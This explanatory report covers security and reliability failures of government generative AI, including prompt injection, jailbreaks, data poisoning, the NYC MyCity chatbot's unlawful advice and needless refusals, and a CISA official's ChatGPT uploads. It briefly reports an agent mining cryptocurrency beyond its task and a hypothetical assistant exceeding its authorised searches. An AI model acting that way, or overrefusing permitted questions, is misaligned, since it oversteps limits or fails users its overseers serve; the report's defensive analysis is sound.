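# How government generative AI systems are hacked or go wrong, and how severe the failures are

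## What a government generative AI system consists of and how it can fail

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or computer code on request. Public bodies use it to answer citizens' questions, summarise files and draft letters, and some now let it carry out office tasks in other software. A government generative AI system is a language or image model together with the instructions, data, software connections and permissions that a public body gives it. The definition covers more than the model because an office that lets a model read tax records runs very different risks from one that lets the same model read a public website.

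Government generative AI systems come in three main forms. A public chatbot answers questions from anyone who visits a website, usually using published guidance. A staff assistant searches documents and drafts text for an employee, who decides what to do with the result. An agent uses other software to carry out a task in several steps. For example, it might check an application, request a missing document and then update the record.

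These forms have no sharp boundaries. *Beyond Generation* (2026), a report from NASCIO, the association of US state chief information officers (CIOs), describes five phases from assistant to agent. In the first, the model drafts and people act. In the second, it keeps track of a conversation and draws on the agency's own documents. In the third, which NASCIO treats as the tipping point, the software takes small actions within set limits, such as filing a help ticket. In the fourth, it manages a case across several systems over days or weeks, and in the fifth, it starts work before anyone asks. An office can move from an assistant to an agent without buying anything new, by letting an existing tool do more.

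### How widely governments use these systems

The most quoted adoption figure comes from NASCIO's *The 2025 State CIO Survey* (2025), which surveyed 51 state and territorial CIOs in the summer of 2025. Of these, 82% said that employees in their own organisation, who are mostly technology workers, used generative AI tools in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier. Each CIO gave one answer for all of these employees, so the figure is a share of CIOs and does not show how many state employees use the tools. NASCIO's *Beyond Generation* wrongly gives it as 82% of employees.

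NASCIO also said that anyone who wants the technology can get it, "sanctioned or otherwise". Staff use of AI tools that the organisation has not approved or cannot see is called shadow AI.

Many state uses in 2025 were trials, and 90% of the CIOs reported pilot projects. Most uses were internal rather than public-facing. A joint study by NASCIO and the consultancy Accenture found that 23% of state CIOs had chatbots or virtual agents running at scale, while 75% had serious concerns about using generative AI in direct services to citizens. Eight states reported agents in production.

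The main source for the civilian federal government is the yearly inventory that the Office of Management and Budget compiles from agencies' reports. The 2025 edition lists 3,611 AI uses across 56 agencies, of which 1,818 were in operation or being piloted, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The inventory covers every kind of AI, including pattern recognition and forecasting, so it overstates generative use by an unknown margin. The growth rate is also uncertain because sources disagree on the 2024 total. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 1,757, which makes the rise 105%, while CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) gives 2,133, which makes it about 69%.

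Three agencies (Health and Human Services, NASA and Veterans Affairs) account for about a third of the entries, which fits the finding in Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) that a few large agencies are responsible for most of the adoption. The inventory is a poor guide to military use. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, points out that the Defense Department is exempt from some of the reporting rules, and its GenAI.mil platform alone hosts many user-built agents and models from several suppliers.

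Civilian agencies also use agents. ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* cites a survey in which 15% of federal technology executives said they were already using agents and another 53% said they were exploring or piloting them. ServiceNow, which sells agent software, sponsored the survey. The Internal Revenue Service uses agents from the software company Salesforce to process requests in its appeals office and two other offices. A Salesforce executive said the agents will not pay out money or make final decisions.

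Oversight has grown too, though often without dedicated funding. StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026) reports that 78% of state CIOs had an AI governance framework in NASCIO's 2026 survey, up from 65% the year before. At least 46 states have someone in charge of AI. But in a separate NASCIO survey of those officials in 33 states and territories, only 44% could set statewide AI policy on their own authority, and 56% had no dedicated AI budget.

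It is harder to establish whether security has suffered. MeriTalk's *Survey Finds AI Governance Gaps Across Federal, State, and Local Governments* describes a poll of 810 public-sector IT staff in the United States and Britain, commissioned by the software vendor SolarWinds. In the poll, 44% said AI-related security incidents had increased over the past year. Federal staff reported an increase more often than state and local staff (58% against 37%), even though federal organisations more often enforced a governance framework. Heavier AI use or better detection could explain the gap.

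### The parts, in one fictional office

Imagine a benefits office that pays housing and income support to 40,000 households and employs 60 caseworkers. Its AI assistant reads citizens' emails, searches case files and drafts replies. The office is fictional, but the work is ordinary. Code for America (2026), a non-profit that helps governments with technology, describes an agent in Maryland that guides residents through benefits applications and a tool in Pennsylvania that checks whether applicants' documents are legible.

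| Part | In the benefits office | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A commercial language model on the supplier's servers | Only the text that the office's software sends it |
| System prompt: standing instructions that the operator gives the model before any user writes to it | A page on tone, benefit rules and privacy | No data of its own, but it influences every draft |
| Retrieval: fetching documents from a store and placing them in the model's input | A search over case files and a guidance manual | All 40,000 case files; the manual, to which any caseworker can add pages |
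| Connected software | The shared mailbox and the case system | All incoming mail and attachments; the drafts folder |
| Permissions | One service account, the same for every caseworker | Read access to all mail and files; write access to drafts only |
| Logs | The full text of every request and draft, kept for a year | Copies of whatever personal data passed through |
| Supplier | The company that hosts and updates the model | The text of requests; the model's behaviour after each update |

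Suppose a claimant emails to ask why her payment fell. A caseworker opens the email and presses a button. The office's software searches for her case file and the relevant pages of the manual, then combines the system prompt, the email and the search results into a single prompt. The supplier's model returns a draft reply. The software saves the draft, and the caseworker reads, corrects and sends it. Because the assistant cannot send mail, alter a case or make a payment, it belongs to the second of NASCIO's phases and is not an agent.

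The weak point of the benefits office's system is its service account, which can open 40,000 case files even though answering a claimant requires only one. Security engineers follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving a system only the data and powers its task requires. The benefits office applied this principle to the account's write access but not to its read access. Offices grant wide read access because one account that has it is much simpler to set up than access that changes with each caseworker and case.

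Without logs, nobody could reconstruct what went wrong after a bad letter, but the logs are also a second store of sensitive records that a separate set of people can read. The *2026 NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (NCSC-IE, 2026), a review of AI in public bodies by Ireland's national cyber security centre, counts logs among the data at risk, along with citizens' records and training data.

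### Why a model cannot reliably tell an order from a document

The model receives the office's instructions, the claimant's email and the case notes as one long sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and computes a likely continuation of it. Suppliers mark which part of the sequence came from the operator and train models to give that part priority, but this training does not guarantee that the model will do so.

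This opens the way to prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts it in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can defeat SQL injection by sending commands and form entries to the database separately, so that the database never runs an entry as a command. Language models have no such separation, and he writes that they "simply do not enforce a security boundary" within the prompt. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports his conclusion that the weakness may never go away entirely, and that defenders should concentrate on reducing its impact.

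The injection is direct if the user types the text and indirect if the text is hidden in content that the system reads. NCSC-IE recounts that a student used direct injection to obtain the hidden instructions of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which is a good reason to keep secrets out of a system prompt. Indirect injection matters more in the benefits office because only caseworkers type requests, but anyone with an email address can put text in front of the model. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's office assistant that researchers disclosed in 2025, used instructions hidden in an email.

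Jailbreaks and data poisoning are often confused with injection. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its safeguards should block, such as instructions for making a weapon. Data poisoning means planting material in training data or a document store so that the system later behaves as the attacker wants. In the benefits office, an attacker could do this by adding a false page to the guidance manual. The categories overlap in practice. Injected text can remain in a system's databases and affect later sessions, according to a Center for Internet Security report summarised in Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*.

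No defence stops every attack, so testers report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. A low rate is weak evidence that a defence works if the testers only replayed old attacks. An adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it, is a harder test.

### Three kinds of failure

Security specialists classify failures by whether they damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. In the benefits office, confidentiality means only people entitled to see a claimant's file can see it. Integrity means records and letters are correct and nobody has tampered with them. Availability means the service works when claimants need it.

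Separately, failures can be divided into three kinds by cause. In an attacker-steered failure, someone outside the chain of authority directs what the system does, through injection, poisoning or another route. A mistaken failure happens without an attacker, as when the model produces a false answer, the search returns the wrong file, or an employee puts data where it should not go. NCSC-IE cites the US National Eating Disorders Association, which withdrew its chatbot in 2023 after a move to generative AI led to harmful dieting advice, apparently for lack of testing after the change. In rogue behaviour, a system acts outside the authority it was given without an attacker steering it. The term does not imply malice or desire in the software. NCSC-IE also describes a 2025 case in which developers reported that an experimental agent had begun to mine cryptocurrency, which was not part of its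 task.

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) follows an international safety report in distinguishing malicious use from malfunction. For systems that can act, malfunction is too broad a category. A model error may lead to a wrong sentence in a draft or to an unauthorised action in a live database. A caseworker who reads the draft can catch the wrong sentence but may never see the database action.

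The same bad letter can have any of these causes. Suppose the assistant drafts a letter to a man and includes the new address of his former wife, who left him because of violence. He may have hidden an instruction in his email that made the assistant look her up. The search may have returned her file because the two share a surname and an old address. Or a later version of the assistant that can run its own searches may have widened its inquiry to "related households" without authorisation. The breach of confidentiality is the same in each case, but the repair depends on the cause. The office would have to treat incoming mail as hostile in the first case, fix its search in the second and restrict the assistant's powers in the third.

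The third case also shows that an assistant can have technical permission to do things the office never authorized. The service account can open the woman's file at any time, but the office only meant the assistant to read the file of the person who wrote in. NCSC-IE calls this excessive agency, meaning more functions, permissions or autonomy than the job needs. Excessive agency does not cause a failure by itself, but it widens the damage from every kind of failure.

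### What is particular to government

Companies run assistants much like this one, and their models fail in the same ways. The failures differ mostly in severity, meaning how bad their consequences are or could be, not how likely the failures are.

People who distrust a benefits office's or tax authority's chatbot cannot switch to another provider, as they could with a shop. They must also hand over information to get what the law entitles them to, or to avoid a penalty, so they cannot protect themselves by withholding it. The records include intimate details such as income, illness, family breakdown and immigration status. If the benefits office loses its mailbox for a week, claimants who need help with rent cannot get their benefits from another office in the meantime.

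A letter from the office can also have legal force. It can set a deadline, demand repayment or refuse a claim, and the recipient has good reason to take it as the law. Someone wrongly told that she does not qualify may never apply, and then she has no refusal to appeal and the office receives no complaint that would alert it to the error. Xavier argues that public responsibility cannot pass to vendors or subcontractors, so the office remains responsible even when it buys the model from a company.

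## New York City's MyCity chatbot: unlawful advice with no attacker

New York City's MyCity chatbot told some business owners that they could do things the law forbids. They had asked ordinary questions, so this was an accidental failure with no attacker. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026), a proposal for protecting government chatbots from hostile users, nonetheless lists MyCity among the consequences of weaknesses that attackers exploit. A filter for hostile messages would not have helped, because the chatbot was meant to serve users such as a landlord with a question about housing vouchers.

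### From launch to closure

Mayor Eric Adams launched the chatbot as a pilot in October 2023, though the city's auditors date the launch to September. In its announcement, *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan* (2023), the NYC Mayor's Office promised business owners "trusted information" from more than 2,000 of the city's web pages. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's Azure AI services.

On 29 March 2024 The Markup, a non-profit newsroom, published the results of its own tests of the chatbot in *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law*. The table below compares four of the reported answers with the law. Section 8, in the first row, is a federal programme that helps low-income tenants pay their rent.

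| Question | The chatbot's answer | The law in New York City |
|---|---|---|
| Do buildings have to accept Section 8 vouchers? | No | Landlords may not reject tenants because of where their income comes from; small buildings can be exempt if the owner or the owner's family lives there |
| Can a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | A 2020 law requires businesses to accept cash |
| Can an employer take workers' tips? | Yes | No, although employers can sometimes count tips toward the minimum wage |
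| Can a landlord lock out a tenant? | Yes | Not if the tenant has lived there for 30 days |

Rosalind Black, housing director at the legal aid group Legal Services NYC, received the lockout answer when she tried the chatbot after hearing of the tests. The chatbot also told her there were no limits on residential rents, although many of the city's apartments are rent-stabilised. The Markup's reporters found similar errors when they asked in other languages.

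The chatbot's answers to the same question varied. It once correctly told a reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers, but when ten staff members then asked the same question separately, all ten got the wrong answer. These tests show that the errors were repeatable, but they do not establish an error rate, because the reporters chose the questions rather than sampling users' questions at random.

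The city kept the chatbot online. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports that Adams said at a press conference on 2 April that his staff would fix the problems. By then the chatbot's page carried a stronger warning not to treat the responses as legal or professional advice. A reporter asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, and it answered yes.

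Over the following months, the city improved some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would accept. In March 2025, it added material from 311, the city's general information service, which extended the chatbot's coverage from business rules to government services more broadly.

The city shut the chatbot down to save money. At a January 2026 press conference about a $12 billion budget gap, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost about half a million dollars. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), a member of his transition team had seen the newsroom's reporting and suggested the cut. By 4 February the chatbot was offline, 22 months after the first story. Building its foundations reportedly cost nearly $600,000, which is close to Mamdani's figure, but nobody has published what it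 cost to run, so its full cost remains unclear. The $100 million sometimes cited for MyCity is the cost of the whole portal, which also takes childcare applications and lists jobs.

### How accurate the chatbot was

The best evidence on the chatbot's later performance comes from *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s*, published on 30 December 2025 by the New York City Comptroller, the city's financial watchdog. The Office of Technology and Innovation, which ran MyCity, told the auditors that more than 95% of the chatbot's answers were accurate. The auditors objected that the office had divided the number of accurate answers by the number of prompts in one of its records, which was smaller than the number of questions users had asked. Dividing by all questions lowered weekly accuracy in August 2025 to between 84.8% and 92.7%. The office had also left out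 answers it had marked as having "Room for Improvement".

The auditors and the office also disagreed about user feedback. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, and 70 of them left a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Fifty of the 70 were negative, or 71%. The office instead put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses, which is roughly 50 divided by 2,200. That calculation treats everyone who left no feedback as satisfied. The auditors' 71% is also a poor measure of general opinion, because annoyed users are more likely to leave feedback, and neither percentage is good evidence of how accurate the chatbot's answers were.

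By 2025 the chatbot was also refusing questions that it should have answered. It turned away questions about rubbish collection, business licences and cash assistance, replying that its knowledge was limited to New York City government topics, although these are all city government topics. According to one of the office's own reports, the chatbot failed to answer 23 of the 48 reviewed questions that it should have answered, including one about who the mayor was. When the auditors asked how far from the property line a restaurant could leave its rubbish, the chatbot refused to answer, but it gave a detailed answer when they asked again in the same words.

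A needless refusal does less damage than a false answer because the user knows to look elsewhere. But making a chatbot more cautious to prevent false answers will usually block some good answers too.

The auditors recommended structured testing to find such flaws. The office replied that it already did this and provided a one-page summary of a 2023 test. The auditors could not tell from the summary whether anyone had checked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers.

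### Why official sources do not guarantee correct answers

The chatbot got the city's laws wrong even though it was supplied with the city's own pages. The causes of particular errors are unknown, because Microsoft declined to discuss its part in the project and the city disclosed little about how the chatbot worked. But supplying a chatbot with source pages is a familiar method, and it can fail at several points.

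A chatbot of this kind uses retrieval, as the benefits office's assistant does. Its software splits the official pages into passages in advance. When someone asks a question, the software gives the model the few passages that seem most similar to the question.

The search can pick the wrong passage, because a passage can resemble the question without answering it. A question about running a shop without cash might bring up a page on card payments and miss the page on the 2020 law. Small changes in wording can also alter the result. The auditors got no useful reply to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but a detailed one when they moved "kid" to the end. Changing "NYC" to "nyc" also made a difference. Either an unstable search or a faulty filter for out-of-scope questions would explain this. The auditors noted that such sensitivity may most harm people with learning disabilities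 or limited English.

Sometimes the search finds the right page but the answer omits a condition or an exception. The rule on tips is easy to garble because an employer may sometimes count tips toward the minimum wage but may not take them. If the model receives only a passage about counting tips, or compresses both points into one sentence, it can produce the false statement that employers may take tips. The voucher rule has an exception for certain small buildings, and an answer based on a passage about that exception could be wrong for all other buildings.

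The model may also answer when it should decline. If the search returns nothing relevant, the chatbot should say that it has not found the rule. But a language model can nearly always produce a fluent answer from patterns in its training data, and a rule that holds in most American cities may not hold in New York. For example, the chatbot told a reporter that there were "no regulations in New York City" requiring businesses to accept cash. To know that no such rule exists, one would have to search all the relevant law. Failing to find a rule in a handful of passages is very weak evidence that there isn't one.

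Finally, language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same question and the same passages can lead to different answers. City officials gave the auditors roughly this explanation for the inconsistent answers. The randomness also means that one correct answer in a test doesn't guarantee that the next user who asks the same question will get it.

### CitizenQuery-UK: how 11 models answered questions about government

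Much of the evidence about MyCity is anecdotal, and it covers only one chatbot. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the problem more generally in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*. The project came from the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, with partners at NASA and several universities. The researchers had a language model write questions and reference answers based on 2,781 pages of gov.uk, the British government's website. They modelled the style of the questions on online forum posts to make them sound like real people. The resulting dataset, CitizenQuery-UK, has 22,066 question-and-answer pairs on subjects such as benefits, tax and housing.

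The researchers tested 11 models, but on only part of the dataset. Seven models answered 7,355 questions each, and four ChatGPT models answered a sample of 500. (Patil is therefore wrong to say that the test used all 22,066.)

Software did the judging. A small classifier first checked whether the model had declined to answer. If it had not, a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, split the answer into separate claims and checked each one against the facts in the reference answer. The score combines two quantities:

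- Precision is the share of the answer's claims that the reference supports.
- Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference, with a maximum of 1.

The final score, F1@K, is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Suppose the reference contains 8 facts and the model makes 12 claims, 6 of which the reference supports. Precision is 0.5, recall is 0.75 and the score is 0.6. An answer can lose marks by making unsupported claims or by leaving facts out.

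The models' average scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi K2 to 0.87 for Claude Haiku 4.5 when they had no example answers to imitate. For a public body, the variation in each model's scores matters more. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median score of 0.96 but an average of only 0.81, so most of its answers were very good and a minority were very bad. An official who tried a few questions before launch would probably see good answers.

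The models almost never declined to answer, with measured refusal rates between 0% and 1.4%. The classifier wrongly flagged about 0.7% of valid answers as refusals, and only Kimi K2's rate was clearly above that error rate. Every question in the dataset had an answer on gov.uk, so a perfect model would have had no reason to decline. The low rates are a concern because the models also answered the questions that they got badly wrong.

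Asking models for shorter answers, one obvious remedy, can make them less accurate. In the paper's tests, six models wrote less when given three example answers to copy, and five of the six became less accurate. The Open Data Institute concluded that models need to prioritize authoritative sources.

The errors Patil reports include wrong advice on welfare eligibility, legal requirements and tax deadlines. The paper does not sort the errors by type, and its score does not separate false claims from omissions.

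A score of 0.87 does not mean that 13% of answers were false, because a claim can be true and still count as unsupported if it is missing from the short reference answer. The reference answers can also be faulty. A language model wrote them, and one of the three examples in the paper is garbled. According to it, a refund typically takes three weeks but "can take up to 10 days" for people who give their bank details.

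The judge may also have been too generous. Claude Haiku 4.5 made about 17 more claims per answer than the reference contained. It could average 0.87 under the formula only if the judge found at least 77% of its claims supported, although the reference answers average only 500 characters. Either the model repeated itself a lot or the judge accepted claims that went beyond the reference. However, the researchers compared a sample of 100 outputs with human judgements and found only minor differences.

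The test's most important limit when applied to MyCity is that the tested models had no search tool. They answered from their training data, while MyCity drew on official pages. The test shows what a model does when retrieval gives it no help, which is when a chatbot most needs to decline to answer.

The newest models in the test came out in late 2025. For 2026, the closest evidence is about GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, which answers only from guidance on gov.uk. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) reports 90% accuracy, up from 76% in the earliest tests. The agency was assessing its own product, but it counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards for published government content, and many of the answers that failed were correct on part of the question. Official sources and better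 models have therefore helped a good deal, though about one answer in ten still fell short.

### A pilot with disclaimers

Leslie Brown, a spokesperson for New York City, defended MyCity as a pilot that would improve and said it had already given thousands of people timely and accurate answers. TechRadar's *A New York business chatbot is sending out some particularly bad information* also quotes her as saying that the site told users about the risks. Ingrid Lewis-Martin, the mayor's chief adviser, compared the chatbot to MapQuest, an online map service that also made mistakes at first.

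The defence has some merit. A shopkeeper who cannot afford a lawyer may be better off using a free service that is usually right than searching 2,000 web pages alone. People misread web pages too, and nobody has measured whether the chatbot's users made more mistakes than they would have without it.

NYU Tandon's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* reports that Julia Stoyanovich, a professor at New York University, called the city's decision to leave the chatbot up "reckless and irresponsible". The main support for her view is what the city told users. When the newsroom ran its tests, the page described the chatbot as "trained to provide you official NYC Business information". A small note warned of occasional errors and another line suggested checking the links, but the chatbot often gave none. Users who needed to ask were unlikely to spot a wrong answer themselves.

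City officials understood that trust was important. At a panel in March 2024, Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, brought up Air Canada's chatbot, which had misinformed a customer, and said, "That can't happen to government."

The pilot label also became less convincing with time, because a pilot is a trial that ends in a decision. MyCity's office knew of serious errors within six months of launch, and in 2025 it told the auditors it had no plans to take the chatbot out of beta testing.

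GOV.UK Chat has a more cautious design. *GOV.UK Chat launches* (Government Digital Service, 2026) explains that the chatbot points users to the original guidance when they should check it and does not attempt to give advice. This is an improvement, but the difference between information and advice is small. A landlord can act immediately on the statement "Landlords do not have to accept vouchers", even if it is presented only as information.

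### Who bears the loss

A small error rate can affect many people. In the summer of 2025, MyCity received about 1,100 questions a month, or 13,200 a year at that rate. If, for illustration, 10% of the answers were wrong, the chatbot would give 1,320 wrong answers a year. If one in 20 of those led someone to act on it, 66 people would do so. The assumed 10% falls within the range that the auditors' recalculation implies, but that range does not separate false answers from merely unhelpful ones. At the same rates, a national service with a million questions a year would give 100,000 wrong answers, and 5,000 people would act on them.

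A clerk who misunderstands the voucher rule misleads only the people that clerk serves, but a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to nearly everyone who asks, as MyCity's did to all ten reporters. The harm then falls mainly on whichever group the rule protects.

A wrong answer often harms someone else more than the person who asked. A landlord who turns away a tenant with a voucher risks a discrimination complaint, but the tenant loses the apartment. If an employer keeps workers' tips, the workers lose that money. The disclaimers were shown only to people using the chatbot, so the tenant and the workers never saw them and had no chance to check the advice.

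The Air Canada case is the usual reference point for liability. The airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about refunds for bereavement travel, and the customer sued. Patil reports that the ruling made the company liable for its chatbot's advice. But the case concerned a private company, so it does not settle whether a city would be liable. The loss was also simpler to remedy, because Air Canada had misdescribed its own refund policy to its own customer and could compensate that customer by paying. If a landlord refuses a tenant's voucher on the chatbot's advice, New York cannot make the refusal lawful by honouring that advice, and compensating the landlord would not help the tenant.

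Anyone seeking redress would also have to show what the chatbot had said. The city's stated policy in 2024 was to review questions to improve the service and otherwise delete the data within 30 days. This protected users' privacy, but a shopkeeper fined a year later would have needed a screenshot, and the city would have struggled to find and warn the people it had misinformed. The Markup noted that it was hard to know whether anyone had acted on the false answers.

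## The US cyber agency chief who put restricted files into public ChatGPT

MyCity gave its users bad information, but staff can also do harm by giving a chatbot information it should not have. In the summer of 2025, Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), reportedly uploaded restricted government papers to the public version of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. CISA is the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that helps defend federal agencies and critical infrastructure against hackers. The reports mention no attacker or malfunction, so this was a mistaken failure, like MyCity's.

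### The uploads and CISA's reply

Politico first reported the story on 27 January 2026, citing four unnamed DHS officials. According to a summary by the broadcaster TRT World, Gottumukkala asked for special permission to use ChatGPT soon after he joined CISA in May 2025, at a time when DHS blocked it for most employees. He then uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only", a label for sensitive material not meant for the public. None of the documents were classified.

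CISA's monitoring software raised several alerts. Eastern Eye's *US cyber chief uploaded sensitive government files to ChatGPT despite security warnings* reports more than one in the first week of August alone. The software apparently detected the uploads without stopping them. Senior DHS officials, including the department's chief information officer and its acting general counsel, then assessed whether the uploads had harmed government security. DHS policy requires an investigation after such an exposure and allows penalties ranging from retraining to suspension of a security clearance. Reporters could not establish what the review concluded.

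CISA spokeswoman Marci McCarthy defended Gottumukkala's access to the tool, saying he "was granted permission to use ChatGPT with DHS controls in place" and that the use was "short-term and limited". According to her fuller statement in The Independent's *Trump’s head of cyber security uploaded ‘sensitive’ materials to a public ChatGPT*, he last used it in mid-July 2025, under a temporary exception that some other employees also had.

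The statement does not settle whether the uploads broke the rules, because McCarthy did not say whether the exception allowing ChatGPT use also covered restricted papers, or what the "DHS controls" were. Weslan Hansen of MeriTalk also pointed out that a last use in mid-July does not match alerts in August. Either one account is wrong or the software flagged the uploads weeks late. If the alerts were late, the files had been on OpenAI's servers for two weeks or more before CISA noticed.

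Politico's sources were anonymous, and at least one was hostile. That official said Gottumukkala had "forced CISA's hand" to get ChatGPT and then "abused it". But CISA confirmed the exception and did not dispute the uploads in its statement.

On 5 February Senator Charles Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala to request copies of the uploaded documents and the review's findings, and to ask whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the files. He set a deadline of 19 February, but no reply appears to be public. Later that month DHS moved Gottumukkala to a post at its headquarters. Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026) quotes a senior DHS official who praised his work and did not link the move to the uploads, so the move is not evidence that DHS disciplined him.

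Outsiders cannot say how severe the leak was without seeing the documents. Contracting papers can be routine forms, but they can also contain bidders' prices or describe the security products an agency relies on.

### What happens to an uploaded file

When someone attaches a file to a ChatGPT conversation, a copy goes to OpenAI's servers. Software there retrieves the relevant parts for the model, much as the benefits office's assistant does with a case file. The copy remains on the servers after the model answers, and the agency doesn't control it.

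The type of account determines what OpenAI may do with its copy. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train models on content from personal accounts but by default does not train on content from business customers. The business terms are the default for an agency that buys ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, but its contract may change them. The table compares the standard terms in 2026 and includes a court order that applied in 2025. The entry on OpenAI's access to Enterprise conversations relies on a guide by Usercentrics, a privacy software vendor, and is less certain than the rest.

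| | Personal account | ChatGPT Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| Training | On by default; users can opt out | Off by default; the customer can opt in |
| Retention | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal duties | The customer sets the period; deleted chats go within 30 days, with similar exceptions |
| Who at the supplier may look | Authorised staff and contractors, to investigate abuse or security incidents, give support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve models | Authorised staff, to resolve incidents, recover chats with the customer's permission or comply with the law |
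| 2025 court order to preserve chats | Covered | Exempt |

These rules make an upload hard to undo. According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, opting out of training affects only new conversations, so changing the setting after an upload does not protect the file. Deleting the conversation may not remove the file either. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says that a file the user has saved separately remains until the user deletes that copy too.

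The court order arose from the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and required the company to keep consumer chats, including deleted ones, until 26 September 2025. In an October 2025 update to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI said it still stored a limited set of data from April to September 2025, which only a small legal and security team could open. Gottumukkala uploaded the files during those months. If he used a personal account, deleting the files in August would not have removed them from OpenAI's systems, and the stored set may include them. Neither CISA nor the press has specified the type of account.

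### Exposure to the supplier and to other users

Several news reports implied that the files might have become available to other ChatGPT users. The Independent wrote of potential exposure to "nearly one billion users". Eastern Eye wrote that sharing material with OpenAI means "it can be used to help answer prompts from other users". Both reports conflate two risks, one much more likely than the other.

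ChatGPT does not search one person's uploads to answer another person's question. An OpenAI help page describes file content in a conversation as "only visible to you". Someone else could still see a file if the user shared the project containing it or had their password stolen, but no report suggests that either happened.

Training is a slower and much less certain route to disclosure. The account's settings would have to allow it, and OpenAI would have to include the file in a training set without removing the sensitive details. The model would then have to memorise the passage, and someone would have to write a prompt that drew it out. Language models do sometimes repeat their training text word for word, especially text that occurs many times in the data, but they are unlikely to do so with a contracting paper that one official uploaded once. SC Media described the risk more accurately,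 saying that training could lead to disclosure.

Every upload exposes a file to OpenAI, even if no other ChatGPT user ever sees it. The company stores content in the United States and around the world, and tells consumers not to enter sensitive information that they "would not want reviewed or used". Its staff may have a legitimate reason to open a file, a court may order the company to keep it, and an intruder in its systems may find it. The CISA case therefore looks much less severe than a public leak or a deliberate data theft of the kind attempted in EchoLeak, but the agency still lost control of papers it had marked as restricted.

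### A partial case of shadow AI

This incident only partly fits the label "shadow AI", because CISA had approved the tool and the agency's software detected the uploads. But CISA may not have approved using restricted files with it. A register of permitted tools would not have caught that, because it would have listed ChatGPT for anyone with an exception.

The leak was still similar to one caused by shadow AI. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) contrasts shadow AI with the older problem of staff using their own phones and software at work. An unapproved device is equipment the organisation does not manage, while an unapproved chatbot sends the organisation's data to an outside company for processing.

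The three researchers, from the University of New South Wales, call shadow AI the most widespread of the causes they studied. They cite a 2025 survey by the security vendor UpGuard, in which more than 80% of workers used unapproved AI tools and 38% had shared confidential work data with AI platforms. UpGuard has a commercial interest in the problem, and the figures cover workers in general, so they are weak evidence about government.

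### Ten causes and five frameworks

Salahuddin and colleagues classified ten ways that using AI can cause a public body's cyber risk management to fail, and checked whether five well-known frameworks address each one. Two come from NIST, the US standards agency: its Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) and its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). Two are international standards, ISO 27001 for information security and ISO 42001 for managing AI. The fifth, COBIT, covers the governance of information technology.

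"Full" means that a framework has explicit controls for the cause or assigns responsibility for it. "Partial" means that the framework gives general guidance that an organisation would have to adapt substantially, and "none" means that it has no relevant provision.

| Cause of failure | What it means | Coverage in the five frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Speed asymmetry | Staff adopt tools in minutes; rules take months or years | Partial in AI RMF, none in the others |
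| Governance vacuum | No unit is responsible for staff use of AI | Partial in all five |
| Absent AI procurement policy | Buyers do not check training data, retention or resistance to attack | Full in AI RMF, partial in the others |
| Capacity overload | Security teams are too small for the added work | Partial in CSF, none in the others |
| Alert fatigue | False alarms hide real threats | None in all five |
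| Supply chain exposure | A breach at the supplier reaches its government clients | Full in CSF and ISO 27001, partial in the others |
| Shadow AI | Staff use tools without security approval | None in all five |
| Data sovereignty exposure | Citizens' data goes to platforms in other countries | Full in ISO 27001, partial in the others |
| Opaque AI decisions | Nobody can trace or challenge the reasoning | Full in AI RMF and ISO 42001, none in the others |
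| Lack of staff AI literacy | Staff do not understand the tools or their limits | Partial in all five |

The paper's main finding is that no framework covers shadow AI. The researchers found none with ways to detect it, registers of approved uses or rules for unapproved ones. The paper also says that no framework covers speed asymmetry or the governance vacuum, but its own ratings contradict this, since only shadow AI and alert fatigue are rated "none" for every framework.

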